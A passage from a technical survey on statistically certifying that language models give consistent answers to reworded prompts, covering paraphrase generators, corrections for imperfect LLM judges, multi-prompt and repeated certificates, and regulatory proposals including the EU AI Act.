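independent paraphrases. With 200 paraphrases in batches of five and a correlation of 0.5, this is $200/3$, or about 67. If none of the 200 changes the answer, the formula for independent draws gives an upper bound of 1.5%, while 67 independent draws would support only 4.4%.

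The second figure isn't a guarantee either, because the tester can't estimate the correlation from a sample without disagreements. The tester can get a valid bound by treating each batch as one draw and recording whether any of its five paraphrases changed the answer. Forty batches without a change give an upper bound of 7.2% on the probability that a batch contains one. The same bound holds for a paraphrase picked at random from a batch, because any paraphrase that changes the answer also makes its batch count as a change.

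A better solution is to make 200 separate calls and take one paraphrase from each. The generator's temperature then has to be above 0, because at 0 repeated calls with the same prompt would return essentially the same list. Chataigner and colleagues set it to 0 so that others could reproduce their results.

### Generators that favour or attack the target model

The bound remains valid if the target model writes its own paraphrases. However, the model may choose wordings that are easy for it to interpret, which would make the certificate less relevant to users. A model that writes, filters and answers the paraphrases can also make the same mistake at each step. If it misses a condition in the question, it may omit that condition from the paraphrase, approve the paraphrase and give the same answer as before. To avoid bias, Chataigner and colleagues did not test the two models that generated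 their variants.

Existing results do not show a clear advantage for models related to the one that wrote the paraphrases. GPT-4.1-mini wrote and filtered the paraphrases for Faghih and colleagues, and was also one of the models they tested. On GSM8K, its average accuracy over all wordings was 5.3 points below its accuracy on the original questions, compared with 4.3 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.9 for GPT-4o. In the experiments by Romanou and colleagues, GPT-4o's paraphrases lowered the accuracy of GPT-5, another OpenAI model, by 5.7 points when it ran with minimal reasoning. This was the largest drop of any model in the main comparison. Neither study was designed to test whether related models have an advantage. A proper test would change the model that writes the paraphrases while keeping the questions and target models the same.

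Other generators are designed to find failures. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) studied models that outline an object in an image from a written description. It compared ordinary paraphrasing with a program that repeatedly adjusts a paraphrase to make the outline worse. For one model on one collection of images, ordinary paraphrasing reduced the quality of the outline by at least 10% in 25% of cases, and the search did so in 42%. The 42% is the share of cases in which the search succeeded, not the share of paraphrases that cause a failure. Some of these successes may also rely on invalid paraphrases. In a check of the study's automatic judge, human labellers rejected about a third of the paraphrases it had accepted, although they also penalised changes in punctuation and capital letters.

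The generator that Yu and colleagues trained to cause errors can support a certificate if it is frozen before the test, because its draws are then i.i.d. A generator that adapts to the target's answers during the test does not produce i.i.d. draws, unless the tester restarts it for every trial and counts each complete search as one draw, as in LLMCert-T. The certificate then bounds the probability that a search of that length finds a failure, which is weaker than a guarantee against every possible attacker.

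A model that passes a test with a hostile generator may still do badly with ordinary users, because the generator may rely on a few effective tricks learned in training and rarely write common wordings. A tester can cover both cases by choosing an ordinary or a hostile generator with equal probability for each draw. The failure rate under either generator is then at most twice the certified rate.

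### What the certificate must disclose

A reader needs the following information about the variants, in addition to the bound, confidence level, judge and target model:

- the generator's name, version, temperature and full instruction, including any examples
- whether the generator is the target model or a close relative of it, and whether the target's training included the generator's paraphrases
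- how many paraphrases came from each call, and how the calculation treated those from the same call
- every filter, the share of paraphrases it rejected, and what the tester did after a rejection
- how the tester handled duplicates
- the definition of a valid paraphrase, how many paraphrases people checked against it, and an upper bound on the invalid share
- whether anyone trained or selected the generator to cause failures, and whether it received the target's answers during the test
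- whether the bound is for the generator's paraphrases only or also for users' prompts, and in the second case, the assumed $W$ or $d$ or the sample of real prompts that supports the claim

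## Errors in judging whether two answers agree

For multiple-choice questions, the judge can be a rule that compares two letters, which makes no mistakes as long as the replies have the expected format. Free-text answers are harder to judge. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same thing in context but score 0% on a measure of shared words.

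One solution is an entailment classifier, a small model that estimates whether one text follows from another. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) uses one to check whether a generated answer implies the reference answer. A good classifier would reject the wrong football answer that passes a search for the word "Liverpool".

Another way to judge agreement is to ask a language model. In *SciEGQA* (2025), which tests question answering on scientific documents, the majority verdict of several model judges matched human reviewers on 184 of 200 answers. Judging a whole set of answers is harder. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), model judges scored how well five answers agreed in meaning. Their scores exactly matched those of human experts only 66% of the time.

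A judge's accuracy also depends on how many difficult cases the test contains. The judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) were correct on about 96% to 97% of answers overall, but on only 62% to 66% of ambiguous ones.

Even a 4% error rate in the judge matters when a tester wants to certify a disagreement rate of 5%. The Clopper-Pearson bound is still valid, but it applies to how often the judge reports a disagreement, which may differ from how often the answers actually disagree.

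### The correction

Two numbers describe the judge's errors. The true positive rate $T$ is the probability that it reports a disagreement when the answers really disagree, as determined by careful human reviewers. The false positive rate $F$ is the probability that it reports one when they agree. If the true inconsistency rate is $p$, the judge reports disagreements at the rate

$$p_J = pT + (1-p)F.$$

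The first term counts the real disagreements that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{p_J - F}{T - F}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the judge reports disagreements for 8% of variants, with a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 90%. The true disagreement rate is then $(0.08 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05)$, or about 3.5%. Out of 1,000 variants, about 35 answers truly disagree, and the judge detects 32 of them. It also wrongly reports disagreements for 48 of the 965 that agree, so most of the reported disagreements are false alarms.

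The formula works only if $T$ is larger than $F$, and it becomes unstable when they are close. If $T - F$ is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one.

### False alarms and missed disagreements

False alarms raise the observed disagreement rate and can make a good model fail, while missed disagreements lower it and can make a bad model pass. The first formula implies that $p_J \ge pT$, so $p \le p_J/T$. If a judge misses half of the disagreements, the observed rate can be as low as half the true rate.

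A judge's overall rate of agreement with humans does not show how often it wrongly accepts answers and how often it wrongly rejects them. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) matched human reviewers on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. By the published counts, it rejected about 97% of the incorrect answers but also 15% of the correct ones. With error rates like these, even a perfectly consistent model would appear to disagree with itself 15% of the time, so a tester could not certify a low disagreement rate without correcting for the judge's errors.

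LLMCert-B's detector for gender bias, by contrast, errs mostly by missing bias. Chaudhary and colleagues compared it with the majority view of three human annotators on 490 pairs of answers, 70 from each of seven models. It matched them on 76% of pairs. When it reported bias, the annotators agreed 93% of the time, but it found only half of the pairs that they considered biased. These three figures imply a false positive rate of about 3%.

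If a detector finds no bias in 50 pairs, the rate at which it detects bias could still be as high as 7.1%. If it finds only half of the biased pairs, the true rate of bias could be as high as 14%. For GPT-4 with jailbreak mixtures, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unbiased result were 0.80 and 0.96. Correcting for a detector with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 3% changes these bounds to about 0.64 and 0.98.

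Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are probably too high because of the missed cases. They also suggest that combining many observations often smooths out the detector's errors. Averaging reduces random variation, but it cannot recover cases the detector systematically misses. The human labels are also imperfect, since the team thinks some of the supposed false alarms are real bias.

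The detector's true positive rate of 50% and false positive rate of 3% cannot apply to every model, because with those rates it would report bias in at most 50% of pairs. For Mistral 7B with jailbreak mixtures, the average upper bound on unbiased results was 0.42, so the detector reported bias in roughly 58% of pairs or more. At least one of these rates must have been higher for Mistral's answers than for the mixed sample.

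### Keeping the guarantee when the error rates are estimates

In practice, the tester has to estimate $T$ and $F$ from pairs of answers that people have labelled. Inserting the estimates into the formula gives an estimate of $p$, but a certificate needs an upper bound. The tester can get one in three steps:

1. Divide the permitted error of 5% equally among the three estimates, which leaves about 1.67% for each.
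2. Calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on $p_J$ and lower bounds on $T$ and $F$.
3. Insert these three bounds into the formula.

This is the least favourable combination, because a lower $T$ means that the judge misses more disagreements and a lower $F$ means that more of the reported disagreements are real. The chance that any of the three bounds is false is at most 5%, so the result holds with 95% confidence.

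Suppose the judge reports 80 disagreements in 1,000 variants. In a separate set of labelled pairs, it catches 180 of 200 disagreements and raises 10 false alarms on 200 agreeing pairs. The bounds are 10.0% for $p_J$, 84.5% for $T$ and 2.3% for $F$, which gives

$$\frac{0.100 - 0.023}{0.845 - 0.023} \approx 9.4\%.$$

This is far above the estimate of 3.5%, but the table shows that other uses of human labels can give smaller bounds. The fourth row is for the case where people find 14 disagreements in a random sample of 400 variants. The last row applies if they confirm 32 of the 80 disagreements the judge reported.

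| Method | Human labels | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's reported rate, without correction | 0 | 9.6% |
| Correction with estimated error rates | 400 | 9.4% |
| Correction if the error rates were known exactly | – | 5.4% |
| Human labels only | 400 | 5.4% |
| People check every reported disagreement | 280 | 5.3% |

Most of the loss in the second row comes from uncertainty about $F$, which applies to nearly all pairs when disagreements are rare. At a true disagreement rate of 3.5%, an error in $F$ shifts the corrected rate 27 times as much as an equal error in $T$.

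The last method avoids this problem because people remove the false alarms directly. The tester then only has to divide an upper bound on the rate of confirmed disagreements (4.5%) by a lower bound on $T$ (85%). The 280 labels are the 80 checks and the 200 disagreeing pairs used to estimate $T$.

If 3.5% of pairs disagree, people would have to label about 5,700 random pairs to find those 200 disagreeing ones. A tester could take disagreeing pairs from other questions or models instead, but the judge's error rates might be different on those pairs.

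### When a judge is better than human labels alone

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a hypothesis test. The tester names a limit $p_0$ and tries to reject the hypothesis that the true failure rate is $p_0$ or more. A small human-labelled sample provides estimates of $T$ and $F$, and the judge labels a much larger sample. The limit on the true rate becomes a limit on the judge's reported rate:

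$$p_0' = F + (T-F)\,p_0.$$

With $T = 90\%$ and $F = 5\%$, a limit of 5% becomes 9.25%. The test lowers this by a margin for the uncertainty in all three estimates, and the model passes if its reported rate is below the result. In the example with 1,000 variants and 400 labelled pairs, the margin lowers the limit to 6.4%, so a model with a reported rate of 8% fails. It would pass if the original limit were about 7% instead of 5%. This is tighter than the 9.4% from the three-way split, because the test combines the uncertainties instead of assuming that all three estimates are wrong in the worst direction at once.

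The guarantee is weaker, however. Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the chance of certifying a bad model to the chosen level plus a remainder of unspecified size that shrinks as the samples grow, although they describe this as finite-sample control. The test also relies on a normal approximation, which they note may be inaccurate for very small labelled samples or rare failures. They suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a possible remedy.

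Consistency certificates usually deal with rare failures, so a random sample of 100 labelled pairs might contain only three disagreements. If the judge detects all three, $T$, the share of disagreements it detects, is estimated as exactly 100%, and the test allows for no uncertainty in that estimate. But a judge that misses half of all disagreements would still detect all three 12.5% of the time.

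Feng and colleagues also derive when their test is more likely to pass a good model than a test that uses the human labels alone. With large samples and many more judge labels than human ones, this requires

$$(T-F)^2 > \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[\frac{p_0^2\,T(1-T)}{p} + \frac{(1-p_0)^2F(1-F)}{1-p}\right].$$

When the true rate is 3.5%, the limit is 5% and $T = 90\%$, the judge helps only if its false positive rate is below about 2%. If its false positive rate is 5%, the tester would do better to ignore the judge.

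The simulations used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Other experiments tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe model responses. The judge helped when it was accurate, but the test always did worse than an ideal version that knew $T$ and $F$ exactly.

Prediction-powered inference, a competing family of methods, usually did better too. It adjusts the failure rate in the human labels by the difference between the judge's average on the large sample and its average on the labelled sample. Feng and colleagues accept some loss of power because their method shows how the judge errs, which helps a tester choose a better judge.

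### Accepting some bias for lower variance

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, jointly estimate the failure rate, $T$, and $F$. Their method finds the three values that make all the human and judge labels most probable, but restricts $T$ and $F$ to 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels. This prevents a few unusual labels from producing implausible error rates.

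If an interval excludes the true value, the estimate is biased. To study this, Shen and colleagues analysed a simpler version that fixes $T$ and $F$ at chosen values. If those values are slightly wrong, the variance still shrinks with more data, but the bias remains. The method can therefore be better than an unconstrained estimate in small samples but worse in large ones. As in the three-way split, errors in $F$ matter most when failures are rare.

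In the experiments, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with competing methods. A version that estimates the error rates separately for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, getting the same reductions by adding labels would take about 10% and 40% more labels.

The result is an estimate without a guaranteed upper bound, so it cannot replace the three-way split in a certificate. The analysis also does not cover intervals calculated from the labels used for estimation. A tester could still use the estimate to judge whether a full certification test is likely to succeed.

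### Errors that vary with wording, length and model

All these corrections assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled pairs and on the answers in the test. Suppose the false positive rate is 5% on the labelled pairs but only 2% on the test answers. With a reported rate of 8% and $T = 90\%$, the true rate is 6.8%, almost twice the 3.5% that the tester would calculate.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software, built at the RAND Corporation, that tests language model judges by editing the answers they grade. Some edits should not affect the verdict, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing or lengthening the answer. The software also rewrites some answers so that the correct verdict changes. On HarmBench, a test for harmful responses, four judges on average gave the expected verdict 50% to 62% of the time after layout changes,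 72% after paraphrasing and 77% after lengthening.

Identical copies of unedited answers scored only 68%, so the edits did not cause all of these errors. On FORTRESS, a test for misuse related to national security and public safety, the order was different, with paraphrases scoring 58% and layout changes 73% to 83%. Most tests used only ten original answers, and a score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%. The results show that a tester should check the judge, but they are weak evidence of which edits are worst.

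The harness also altered records of AI agents at work, with 16 cases that violated the rules and 16 that did not. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 81% of the cases correctly. Claude missed 31% of the violations and wrongly flagged 6% of the other cases, while Gemini missed 12.5% and wrongly flagged 25%. If they made the same errors when judging whether answers disagree, Claude would be more likely to pass an inconsistent model and Gemini to fail a consistent one.

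Stronger judges reduce these problems but don't eliminate them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias from meaningless padding was 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the strongest ones. A majority vote among copies of the same judge helped less than expected because the copies tended to make the same mistakes. The relationship between length and accuracy varied between datasets in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026).

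The judge's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Gemma 4 31B to judge answers to exam questions. In mathematics, $T - F$ was 0.64 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 for those by Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Using the error rates measured on one model's answers for both models could reverse which model appeared more accurate.

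A judge's error rates can also depend on the question. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge was wrong on 4.7% of verdicts, but its errors clustered on particular questions. An error rate averaged over many questions may therefore be wrong for a certificate about one base prompt. The safest labelled pairs for estimating error rates come from the same base prompt, variant distribution and target model as the test. If answer lengths vary widely, the tester can estimate the rates separately for short and long answers, though this requires more labels.

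Rewording a model judge's prompt can change its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found low agreement between verdicts from differently worded judge prompts, although human annotators rated the prompts as largely equivalent. A tester who tried several judge prompts and kept the one with the fewest reported disagreements would invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on separate data, or dividing the permitted error among all the judges tried.

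## From one prompt to many prompts, model updates and regulation

A certificate for the football question covers one base prompt, but a company that runs a sports chatbot wants to know about every question its users might ask. Let $B$ be a probability distribution over base prompts, such as a random pick from last month's questions, and let $p(b)$ be the inconsistency rate of base prompt $b$. The overall rate is the average

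$$P = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim B}[\,p(b)\,].$$

To certify $P$, the tester draws a fresh base prompt for each test, obtains a reference answer, then draws one variant and compares its answer with the reference. Some prompts may be far more fragile than others, but the tests are independent and each fails with probability $P$. The number of failures is therefore binomial, and the Clopper-Pearson bound applies unchanged. If 59 base prompts with one variant each produce no disagreements, the overall rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence. A certificate for a single prompt needs the same number of variants, but here each test also needs its own reference answer, which brings the total to 118 queries.

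### Fragile prompts behind a low average

Suppose that 4% of base prompts get a different answer on half of their variants, and the other 96% never do. The overall rate of changed answers is $0.04 \times 0.5 = 2\%$, but the rate for the affected prompts is 50%.

With one variant per prompt, a tester cannot tell this model from one that has a rate of 2% on every prompt, because both produce about 20 disagreements in 1,000 tests. The tester can tell them apart by trying 20 new variants of each prompt that failed. About half of the new variants will fail for the first model and about 2% for the second. These results do not belong in the bound on $P$, because the tester picked the prompts for having failed. The first round also catches only about half of the 40 fragile prompts in the sample.

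A bound on $P$ limits how many prompts can be fragile. If $P$ is at most 5%, at most 10% of prompts can fail half the time or more. For a stronger statement, the tester can draw 59 prompts and try 29 variants of each. A prompt with a disagreement rate of 10% or more has at least a 95% chance of producing a disagreement in 29 variants. If none of the 1,711 variants disagrees, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 5.2% of prompts have a rate that high.

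Testing many variants of only a few prompts can lead a tester to underestimate the disagreement rate. With 100 variants of each of ten prompts, the tester in the example above would draw no fragile prompt 66% of the time, and would then see no disagreement in 1,000 queries. The formula for independent draws would give an upper bound of 0.3%, although the true rate is 2%. The independent draws here are the ten prompts, like the batches of paraphrases from a single call, and ten draws without a failure support an upper bound of only 26%. The 1,000 queries are still useful for learning about those ten prompts.

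NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces a guide to evaluation statistics from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction for accuracy. Benchmark accuracy describes a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy describes the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions, so two models can differ reliably on the benchmark without differing reliably in general. In a real example from NIST, a group of models scored about 83% on both a set of table puzzles and a set of logical fallacies, but the pattern of results differed. The models' results were steadier on any single table puzzle than on a single fallacy question, but varied more from one table puzzle to another.

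### How many rewordings a benchmark needs

Benchmark developers face a related problem, since a new instruction or answer format can change a model's score on a whole collection of questions. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, describe how to choose the number of "resamplings", each of which is a run of the benchmark with randomly chosen wording and formatting. They call a number of resamplings reliable if the average score and its variance both land within 0.01 of their true values at least 90% of the time. The recipe works as follows:

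1. A reference model answers the benchmark under 100 resamplings, and the mean and variance of its 100 scores stand in for the true values.
2. For each smaller number $n$, the program takes subsets of $n$ resamplings and records how far their mean and variance stray from those of all 100.
3. It picks the smallest $n$ at which the 95th percentile of these deviations is no more than 0.01.
4. Every other model then runs on that many random resamplings.

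Lior and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 on MMLU, GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) and SimpleQA. For the two multiple-choice benchmarks, they varied the instructions and the order, labels and separators of the options. The ranges of scores often overlapped, so a developer could pick a wording that favoured almost any ranking. The number of resamplings needed depended on both the model and the benchmark.

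The published variances show that this dependence can be large. On MMLU, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 5.6 points across resamplings, while the other four models had standard deviations of at most 1.4 points. If the averages roughly follow a bell curve, estimating the mean to within one point 90% of the time takes about 84 resamplings for DeepSeek-V3 and at most six for the others. Llama 3.3 70B was the reference model, so a number chosen for it could be far too small for DeepSeek-V3. Lior and colleagues suggest using a small, cheap model as the reference, because Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many resamplings as the larger Llama model. That result is encouraging for models in the same family, but DeepSeek-V3's high variance is a reason not to rely on this approach across families.

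The recipe is also biased towards choosing too few resamplings. It compares each subset with the 100 resamplings that contain it, so the deviation must shrink to zero as $n$ approaches 100. Even with DeepSeek-V3 as its own reference, the recipe would stop at about 55 resamplings for the mean, and the average of 55 fresh ones would be off by more than a point about 18% of the time. A larger pool reduces this bias but costs more. Running the reference model already cost $420, compared with $60 to $100 for each of the others.

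ReliableEval therefore helps a tester plan, but it does not produce a certificate, because it estimates an average score rather than how often answers change. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) addresses fragile cases more directly by estimating the whole spread of scores across prompt templates, including the low end. It can do this for 100 templates on MMLU with about as many model queries as two ordinary runs, because it fits a statistical model that shares information between templates and questions. Its estimates converge to the true values as data accumulate, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound that holds at every sample size.

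*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tests literary and linguistic analysis, using rewording in the spirit of ReliableEval, and handles the two levels of questions and rewordings well. The researchers put up to ten versions of each of 222 questions to 17 models and averaged the scores within each question first, then across questions. They resampled whole questions 5,000 times to get confidence intervals, which treats the test as 222 independent units instead of 2,131. They excluded another 14 questions from the comparison because these had no acceptable rewording. A certificate built this way would cover only the kinds of question that a generator can reword.

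### Many certificates at once

A tester who wants a guarantee for each prompt needs a separate certificate for each one. In its tests of gender bias, LLMCert-B issued 250 certificates for every model and prefix type. If each has a 5% chance of being false, an average of 12.5 of the 250 will be false. If the tests are also independent, the chance that all 250 are true is about 3 in a million.

To make all 250 bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, the tester divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, which leaves $0.05/250 = 0.0002$ for each. A 5% bound then takes 167 variants per prompt with no disagreements, instead of 59, and the total rises from 14,750 variants to 41,750. The number of variants per prompt grows slowly as prompts are added, and 2,500 prompts would need 211 each. This method works even if the results for different prompts are related.

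Publishing only the successes makes the problem much worse. Suppose all 250 prompts have a rate just above 5% and the tester tries 59 variants of each. About 12 prompts will pass by luck. If the developer publishes only those 12 certificates, every published certificate is false.

Averaging the 250 intervals does not solve this, and it does not give a 95% interval for the average either. Take the best possible result under LLMCert-B's design, in which all 50 prefixes pass for all 250 prompt pairs. With the two-sided intervals that LLMCert-B uses, three different calculations give these upper limits on the failure rate:

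| Calculation | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Average of the 250 separate upper limits | 7.1% |
| Limit on the average rate over these 250 pairs | 0.03% |
| Limit on the overall rate, if the pairs are a random sample from a population | 1.5% |

The first figure is far too high for these 250 pairs. Each separate limit allows for the chance that its 50 draws were lucky, but all 250 samples are very unlikely to have been lucky at once. The second figure uses all 12,500 draws together. The third counts each pair as one draw, because a sample of 250 pairs could easily miss a small group of pairs that always fail.

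Averaged limits can also be too low. In the example with 4% fragile prompts, a tester who tried 1,000 variants of each of ten prompts would get an average upper limit of 0.3% about two times in three, although the overall rate is 2%. The averaged interval narrows as the tester adds variants, even when there are few prompts.

### When a certificate expires

A certificate describes one version of a model with one set of decoding settings and one system prompt, the standing instructions a company puts in front of each user's message. Changing any of these changes the probabilities of the answers. The old count then describes a system that is no longer running, and the statistics don't limit how far the new rate can differ from the old one.

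A model's name may not identify its version. Lior and colleagues list dated releases of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only the general names of DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3. They also ran GPT-4o at temperature 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0, following common practice for each model. A certificate for either model at the temperature tested would not apply to that model at the other temperature.

Retesting a single prompt takes few variants. A company that updates its chatbot every month and wants all 12 of the year's certificates to hold simultaneously needs 107 variants each time for a 5% bound. The variants should be new, because if the developer has used the old ones to fix failures, the model may do better on them than on the rest of the distribution.

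A company with many system prompts can treat them like base prompts and draw one at random for every test. The bound then applies to the average failure rate over all its chatbots. As with base prompts, a low average can hide one chatbot that fails often.

### Levy and Perl's proposal for regulators

Levy and Perl want to make such certificates a condition for selling high-risk AI systems. In their two-stage scheme, published in April 2026, a public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the input domain. The input domain is the set of variations in wording, format or sensor noise that the system must tolerate. The developer then runs a statistical test, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit. A material update or a change in how people use the system requires a new test.

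Levy and Perl mainly argue that somebody has to decide how much failure is acceptable, and that engineers should not make this decision silently while designing a product. They compare the decision to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some accidents in return for mobility. Publishing the limit on failures lets affected people contest it, and publishing the test lets outsiders repeat the measurement and prove a certificate wrong without access to the model's weights. They argue that much current compliance instead consists of documents about process that contain no testable claim about failures. They cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small format changes switched leading models between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

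The proposed test combines RoMA, which assumes normally distributed scores, with an extension called *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023). The extension draws sample images from a category, runs RoMA on each image that the network labels correctly, and averages the results. When the paper applied it to a small image classifier, with 100 images for each of ten categories, the average robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes.

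Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz then used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that a score is wrong by more than five percentage points, and reported a bound of less than 0.16% for the worst category. The inequality requires the full range of possible scores, which is 0 to 1. They instead used a range of five standard deviations either side of the observed average, which they justified by further assuming normality. Scores that average above 99.5% and cannot exceed 100% are unlikely to be normal. With the full range and 100 images, the bound on the chance of a five-point error in a given direction is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. Reducing that bound to 5% would take 600 images.

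The choice of images also affects the score. All the aeroplane images showed an Airbus A320-200, so the score of 99.91% describes that airliner and not aeroplanes in general. Leaving out misclassified images excludes failures that occur without any alteration, such as a car's braking system missing a pedestrian in the original image.

Emergency braking is the worked example in Levy and Perl's proposal. They divide the permitted risk among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

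$$\sum_i w_i \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{condition } i) \le 10^{-9},$$

where $w_i$ is the share of driving time with condition $i$. This is the overall rate $P$ again, with driving conditions in place of base prompts, and it can hide a weak spot in the same way. If glare occurs 0.1% of the time, a system that fails once in a million cases of glare uses up the whole budget. The example contains no measured failure rate, and plain sampling would need billions of draws to establish one this low. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept. They list what a full validation would need: a real deployed system, a limit that a regulator set independently, and repeated certification over successive software updates.

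Levy and Perl acknowledge other weaknesses. Industry has not adopted RoMA or gRoMA, and a badly chosen input domain would produce a certificate that covers the wrong inputs. Random sampling can miss a narrow region where the system fails badly. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the domain, and text is harder to handle than images. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality may also reject systems that are safe enough.

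If the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the domain until the scores pass the normality test, for instance by replacing typing errors with substitutions of similar words. This remedy is questionable. Users do make typing errors, so it would exclude a real source of failures because the method cannot measure it. Levy and Perl would have the certificate flag the excluded region, which helps, but the authority would no longer choose the domain.

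The scheme also lacks a variant distribution and a limit on repeated attempts, both of which a consistency certificate needs. If the authority only listed the permitted rewordings, developers could choose a generator that mostly produces easy ones. Levy and Perl welcome developers retraining a failed system and testing it again, but with no limit on attempts, a system whose rate stayed at 5% would eventually pass by luck.

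None of these problems affects the separation of the two stages. An authority could set a limit of 5%, a variant distribution, a judge, a confidence level and a maximum number of attempts. A Clopper-Pearson bound could then be used to check compliance with the limit without assuming normality.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Levy and Perl argue that no major regulation defines acceptable risk in numbers or provides a way to verify it. This is mostly right for the EU AI Act, but it understates what the Act requires. Under the European Commission's *Article 9* text, developers must test before sale that high-risk systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose", using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance. The Act therefore already requires something like the first stage, but it does not set the threshold's value or reserve that choice for a public authority.

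Article 15 covers robustness. In the online version from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and their instructions must state their accuracy. It is unclear whether "inconsistencies" includes different answers to reworded questions, and "as resilient as possible" sets no maximum rate for these problems. The European Commission's *Article 15* text mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and separately requires resistance to attackers. A developer could use a certificate as part of the evidence under both articles, but neither requires one.

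The duties in Article 15 apply only to high-risk systems (*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). General-purpose models that pose systemic risk fall under Article 55 instead. Article 15 would not normally apply to a chatbot that answers football questions, even if its answers changed often.

The high-risk rules are also not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act. Under the new dates given in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

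Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a developer follows an official harmonised standard, its system is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A standard on robustness could specify the variant distribution, judge, limit and confidence level that the Act leaves open.

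## How sampled certificates differ from worst-case proofs

Suppose that a set $S$ contains every variant of the football question that a tester cares about, and that the variant distribution $D$ draws only from $S$. After 299 consistent variants, the tester can state with 95% confidence that

$$\Pr_{V \sim D}\big[M(V) \text{ disagrees with the reference answer}\big] \le 1\%.$$

A worst-case proof would instead establish that

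$$M(v) \text{ agrees with the reference answer for every } v \in S.$$

The proof is much stronger because it implies an inconsistency rate of zero under every distribution on $S$, so nobody has to defend the choice of $D$. The proof also needs no confidence level. The certificate permits one failure in a hundred draws and does not identify the variants that fail.

More sampling cannot turn a sampled certificate into a worst-case proof. After $n$ consistent variants, the 95% upper bound on the inconsistency rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is above zero for every $n$ and is about 3 in a million after a million variants. A better formula would not help, because a tester who declared the rate to be zero after a million consistent variants would wrongly do so 99% of the time for a model with a true rate of one in a hundred million.

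If $S$ contains $N$ equally likely variants and the model's answers are repeatable, a single failing variant gives a failure rate of $1/N$, so an upper bound below $1/N$ would rule out any failure. Reaching such a bound by sampling takes about $3N$ draws at 95% confidence, while testing every variant once takes $N$ queries and gives a certain answer.

### How a proof works

Exhaustive enumeration is the simplest kind of proof. If the football question has eight phrases with three acceptable wordings each, there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ variants, and the tester can try them all. This requires only the model's answers, so it works for closed models too. With 20 such phrases there are about 3.5 billion variants, and testing them all would take 110 years at one query per second.

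Larger sets require reasoning about the network itself. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main approaches. In constraint solving, the verifier writes the network as a system of equations and inequalities, adds the condition that the output is wrong, and searches for an input that satisfies all of them. Any solution is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property. For networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, this problem is NP-complete, and solving time can grow exponentially with the network's size.

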